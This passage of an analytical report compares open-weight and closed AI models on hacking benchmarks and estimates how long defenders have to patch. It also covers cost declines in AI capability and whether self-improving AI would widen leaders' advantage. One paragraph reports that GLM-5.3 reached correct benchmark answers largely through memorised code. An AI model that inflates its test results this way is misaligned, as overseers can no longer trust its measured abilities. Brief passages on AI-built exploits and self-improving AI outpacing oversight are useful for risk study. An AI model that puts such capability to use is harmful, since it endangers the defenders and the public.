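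Vals, another testing company, found a much smaller gap in November. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a WIRED story, says a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, completed 81%. In the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. If the two networks count equally, DeepSeek's model must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, by about 78% to 75%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

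In tests by a third company, A Security, an open model beat all five closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications, while the best closed model and GLM-5.3, another open model, each found 86%.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI: gain full control through flaws in Chrome | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading models: 20 of 41 on average |
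| Fasano and colleagues: repeated attempts on the same benchmark | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Irregular: long attacks based on real incidents | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |
| Vals: two simulated company networks | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
| A Security: flaws planted in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Best of five: 86% |

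Much of the disagreement comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with different closed models. Anthropic used a model from April, and Irregular's best-known comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. GLM-5.3 can be level with the April model and still be far behind Astra. Anthropic's comparison is more useful for working out how long defenders had after April, while Irregular's is more useful for judging what customers with access to the best closed model can still do that others can't.

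The tests also measure different skills. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led A Security's test of web applications, but it scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking over a program, according to Tom's Hardware. Many real attacks use weak passwords and old, well-known flaws, so an open model can help someone attack a badly run company nearly as much as a closed model can, even if it is almost useless against a well-defended browser.

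A Security's software also supplied each model with 100 leads to investigate and divided the work among four AI agents, which may have hidden the advantage of models that can plan for themselves. The company sells AI security tools, and it did not test Mythos or Astra. Its published costs per confirmed flaw, $0.81 for DeepSeek and between $9.54 and $31.85 for the closed models, leave out much of the surrounding work. GLM-5.3, another open model, cost $10.49, so open models are not always cheaper.

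Some models score well on tests partly because they have memorised the code involved. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the researchers had added to open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what has changed, but this would not help it find flaws in a program it has never seen. Irregular has noticed the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may raise the scores of both open and closed models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also found Kimi K3 brittle in use despite its excellent scores on standard tests. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot.

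Government tests are better evidence than any from the vendors, because the government institutes have nothing to sell and tested open and closed models in the same way. Their results support an estimate that open models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months in 2026.

The lag in general ability seems somewhat longer than the lag in hacking. CAISI, the American institute, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking to a model only four months older. It put DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek itself claimed a lag of three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

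### How much defenders can fix in that time

Attackers usually start using a newly announced flaw before most organisations have fixed it. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, found that in 2018 and 2019 attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after the fix came out. By 2023 the average was 5 days. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were already using, and that 8% remained open after a year.

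These figures predate the models of 2026, which can further shorten the time attackers need. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. According to Kumari, the model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of attention from someone at Anthropic. A beginner might have needed much longer or failed.

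An invented example shows how useful the lag is. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a widely used program at month 0, and the program's maintainers release a fix at month 2. From then on, the share of systems without the fix halves every three months. The last column shows the results if the fix is released at month 4 instead.

| Month when open-weight models catch up | Systems still exposed, fix at month 2 | Systems still exposed, fix at month 4 |
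|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 7 | 31% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 25% |

Shortening the lag from ten months to five therefore triples the number of exposed systems. Each extra month of lag reduces the exposed share by about a fifth, and so does a fix that arrives a month earlier. If organisations installed fixes twice as fast, the exposed share would fall to 25% by month 5 instead of month 8, which in this example has the same effect as three extra months of lag.

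Real organisations don't follow such a smooth curve. If the number of unfixed flaws in Verizon's data had kept halving every 55 days, only 1% would have remained after a year, but 8% did. The slowest organisations take much longer than the rest, and a few more months do little to protect a clinic that never installs the fix.

Assuming a fix at month 2 is also optimistic for many open-source programs. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix in early November, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. An attacker with GLM-5.3 would still have to find those flaws, and may find different ones.

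AISI warns that its results cover only hacking, and there appears to be no comparable public measurement for biology. If biology follows the general lag, defenders have perhaps six to eight months. That is enough time to update the software that screens DNA orders, but far too little to build vaccine factories or clean the air in millions of buildings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

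### What could lengthen the lag

Developers can delay the release of a model's weights. Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the example above, two extra weeks would reduce the exposed share at month 5 from 50% to 45%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

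The lag depends on when the first developer publishes. Suppose three developers could publish equally capable models at months 5, 8 and 11. Persuading the first to wait indefinitely would delay the spread to month 8, and persuading the second as well would delay it to month 11, when 12.5% of systems would still be exposed. In late September, GLM-5.3 seems to have been well ahead of other popular open models at building difficult exploits, since both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's private test. A longer delay by its developer, Z.ai, might alone have given defenders several more months. China's draft export ban could delay releases by all Chinese developers at once.

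Removing hacking skills before release, as Tencent and Moonshot have begun to do, could make open models take longer to catch up in hacking while they keep pace in everything else. Kimi K3 may already show a milder, accidental version of this effect. An American official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 is much better at ordinary programming than at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from.

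### What could shorten it

If distillation works as The Decoder suggests, it shortens the lag more for general skills than for skills a developer blocks. But Z.ai did not have to rely on blocked answers. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having the model practise in controlled environments. Other companies can't prevent this kind of training by stopping people from copying their models' answers.

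Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and it more than doubled the older model's scores on tests of building exploits. Z.ai's description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, says the two share a base model, so all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai writes that this ability grew "faster than we expected". The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same without telling anyone. Toner's fear that somebody would suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking is therefore quite realistic, at least for well-funded groups.

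Theft could remove the lag. Someone who stole the weights of a new closed model before its release would have the model before most defenders did, and comparisons of published models, including AISI's, would not reveal this.

Attackers can also build better software around a weaker model, as the hackers who used ARTEX did. The security expert Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks an open-weight model from 2025 could break into most networks if someone built a good hacking system around it. He was responding to OpenAI's account of how its models reached Hugging Face. Nobody has published a test of his claim on real networks. If he is right, attackers could already do much of what defenders are trying to prevent, and a longer lag between models would mainly protect organisations that are hard to break into.

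## Whether large developers stay ahead once AI builds AI

Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models at hacking, but whether a lead protects people depends on the weapon. Some weapons become dangerous once an attacker's AI reaches a fixed level, however good everyone else's AI is. With others, the attacker has to outdo a defender, and a defender with better AI usually wins.

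Suppose the best developer's model scores 100 on some scale of capability, a small group's model scores 70, and both gain 10 points a year. If building a weapon requires a score of 120, the developer could build it in two years and the group in five, even though the group would still be 30 points behind. But a defence that works whenever the defender is at least 20 points ahead would keep working as long as both sides improved at the same pace.

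| Attack | What the attacker needs | Would a lead in AI protect defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a contagious pathogen | A fixed level of skill | Only a little, because vaccines take so long to test and make |
| Using an unknown flaw in well-kept software | To find the flaw before the defender does | Yes |
| Breaking into a clinic that never updates its software | A fixed level of skill, and a low one | No |
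| Sending a drone swarm against a guarded target | Better guidance or more drones than the defence can handle | Yes, wherever the defence is in place |
| Building self-copying factories in secret | To grow faster than everyone else | Yes, if others notice in time |

### Falling costs help everyone

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why small actors can catch up with a fixed level without catching up with the leaders. If a developer spends i dollars on training, its model's performance is

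p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the amount of computing the money buys, and f_a is the performance developers can get from that much computing. Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Training a program to sort a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Each year, more people can afford a given level of AI performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same progress also means that any given budget buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. A large developer therefore reaches a new capability first, followed by mid-sized companies and then individuals. By the time individuals reach it, the large developer has a more capable model.

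For example, suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on training and a small group spends $100,000. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the group will match the developer's present model in four years. By then, the developer's $1 billion will do what $10 trillion would do today. If the developer also triples its spending every year, the gap between the two budgets will grow from 10,000-fold to 810,000-fold over that time, but the group will still match the developer's present model in four years. Extra spending by leaders therefore helps against weapons that depend on the gap but does not delay weapons that don't.

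A lead can also lose its value when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have brought almost no improvement since. If AI reached a similar ceiling in planning attacks with known pathogens, small groups would catch up completely. The leaders could still run many more copies of their models, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in biology, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

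### How fast the cost of a capability falls

A capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years if the cost fell threefold a year, and $10,000 if it fell tenfold. Researchers' estimates of the yearly rate differ by more than the gap between threefold and tenfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and compared their scores with the computing power used to train them. They estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year. The plausible range is wide, from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, largely because they could measure the effect of extra computing power in only three families of models.

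MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute used to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. This fell sixteenfold per year by one way of averaging the results and about sixtyfold by another. The paper's forecast for the following year is twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses tenfold per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but says he might give a different number on another day.

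| Yearly fall | Cost after four years of a capability that costs $100 million today | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $6.3 million | 10 |
| 3-fold | $1.2 million | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | $77,000 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | $10,000 | 3 |
| 20-fold | $625 | 2.3 |

The estimates cover only the amount of computing needed, but the price of computing also falls. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. At that pace, the $77,000 in the table would fall to about $19,000 after four years.

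A small group working alone might not see such fast falls. Some of the gains come from distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Ho's essay describes an early case in which the student model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing. Somebody has to train the teacher first, so a developer that protects its model's answers can keep some of these savings from others.

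Large developers may also gain more than small ones from better methods. An earlier study found that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing used. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

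If they are right, the cost of a frontier capability may fall more slowly as it approaches a small group's budget. But their experiments used tiny models, and Ho notes that they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to draw conclusions about large ones.

All these figures describe a group that trains its own model, which few would bother to do while they can download one. If every developer kept its weights private and secure, the sixfold and tenfold estimates suggest that a group with $100,000 would have to wait three or four years before it could match a $100 million model. Open release currently cuts that wait to months, so banning it could give defenders several more years, but falling costs would eventually undo the ban's effect.

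### Whether more computing power can hold attackers back

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended the open release of AI models. According to TIME, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can "check bad actors with less compute".

Having more computing could plausibly keep large developers ahead in finding software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each run of a model has an independent 1% chance of finding any particular one. An attacker with enough computing for 10 runs finds about 10 flaws, while a defender with enough for 1,000 runs finds practically all of them. If the defender fixes the flaws it finds, the attacker will almost certainly have none left to use. But more computing won't help with flaws that the defender finds and leaves unfixed.

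The argument is much weaker for biology. A government with a thousand times as much computing power as a terrorist group can't run a vaccine trial a thousand times faster. It also has to find the group, which may be running a downloaded model in private. Pilz and colleagues add that some defences would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, and that large developers may not build them unless governments pay.

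Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, raised a different objection, telling TIME that large actors are not always benevolent and that authoritarian states could use open models to hold on to power.

Zuckerberg said on a podcast that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make open release unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026, he said Meta would resume releasing some open models, starting with Muse Glimmer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases.

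Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, a larger model it had kept private, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone who downloaded Glimmer to attack others would therefore have had a weaker model than Meta's own. That helps the attacker's victims only if Meta lets defenders use Muse Spark.

Zuckerberg's emphasis has also changed. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that if rival laboratories lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". His 2024 argument depended on that same imbalance to keep attackers in check. The two positions are compatible if individuals get good models and institutions keep much more computing power, but then only laws and elections protect individuals from the institutions.

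### How much AI speeds up AI research

Self-improving AI could upset all these comparisons. Companies already use AI heavily in their own research, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect much of the evidence:

- Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
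- In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, while the Claude models of 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

These are the companies' own figures, and more code does not always mean more progress. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, technical workers reported smaller gains, between 1.4 times and 2 times.

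Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model it would if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index the last term is about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

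The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the productivity gain from each point is growing.

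At 9%, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. A 10% increase in research effort would then lead to a further 5.6%, then 3.2% and so on, for a total of about 23%. AI would more than double the effect of each new researcher or chip, but progress would slow without more of them.

This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If their efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. Each point would then need to add only about 7% for acceleration to sustain itself, so 9% would be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, each point has been worth about 4%, which is too little in either case. The public data neither show nor rule out a self-sustaining acceleration.

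Even a real acceleration might soon end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing by 45%, and further improvements could raise that cut to at most 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to accelerate first at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking is often like this, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails, but growing a virus takes days or weeks in a laboratory. If they are right, self-improvement would affect software before biology, and a lead helps defenders most in software.

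### Trials of AI research agents

AI agents have beaten expert researchers at tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster. Much research is less clear-cut, because someone has to choose the question, decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

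The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aim within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half the $3,000 unspent.

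Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test several newer models, which may do better.

The trial suggests that a small group can already get the equivalent of a capable research engineer for a few thousand dollars. The group would still need someone with the judgement to direct the work, as the hackers and rocket builders in earlier cases needed their own expertise.

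### What a small group could afford

Developing a new method costs much more than copying one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest into experiments. At that ratio, if a final training run cost $100 million, all the research computing would have cost about $1 billion. A group can avoid most of that cost by copying a published method, but it has to pay for its own experiments if it wants its AI to discover better ones.

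Small experiments might not be enough to keep improving AI. A survey of past research for Epoch AI found that the biggest advances in algorithms took large amounts of computing to develop and test. If that remains true, a self-improving AI on a few rented machines would soon run out of useful things to try, however clever it was. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, celebrates the Wright brothers, who worked from a bicycle shop, but an AI researcher with their budget would have trouble testing an idea at the scale where it matters.

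Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the alternative, in which better software alone keeps making AI more capable. A shortage of chips would no longer limit AI progress, and dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly. A small group with a downloaded model might start this process on its own, but so could anyone with more chips, who could also run more AI researchers and experiments at once.

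### Whether the gap would widen or close

Faster progress can widen the capability gap between developers even if followers stay the same number of months behind. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is twice as capable as its follower. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between developers could turn into very large differences in power.

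Money would also help large developers stay ahead. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and research. A group that hides its model because it is planning an attack can't sell access to it.

Leaders could widen the gap further by keeping their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that in 2019 OpenAI described how it had built GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about the design of GPT-4. However, a single open release or theft of a model could close most of the gap in a day. A small group doesn't need AI that can improve itself if it can get a copy of a model that has already been improved that way.

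A wide gap would help defenders win contests that depend on having the better AI, provided the leader shares its AI with them. It could also tempt the leader to seize power, or a rival to attack before falling too far behind. It would do little against a pathogen that a small group's weaker AI could already help make. Faster progress might then only make the danger arrive sooner, since the follower in the example would reach any given level six months after the leader, and the leader would reach it much earlier.

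Leaders might respond to these dangers by agreeing to pause. Pilz and colleagues think a pause would probably work only while few developers had the dangerous capability, because falling costs would gradually let others develop it. In the earlier example, if the leader stopped improving its model and efficiency still rose tenfold a year, the group with $100,000 would catch up in four years, and defences that depended on a lead would fail. But the leaders do much of the research that makes training cheaper, so a pause that also covered their research would probably slow the group down too.
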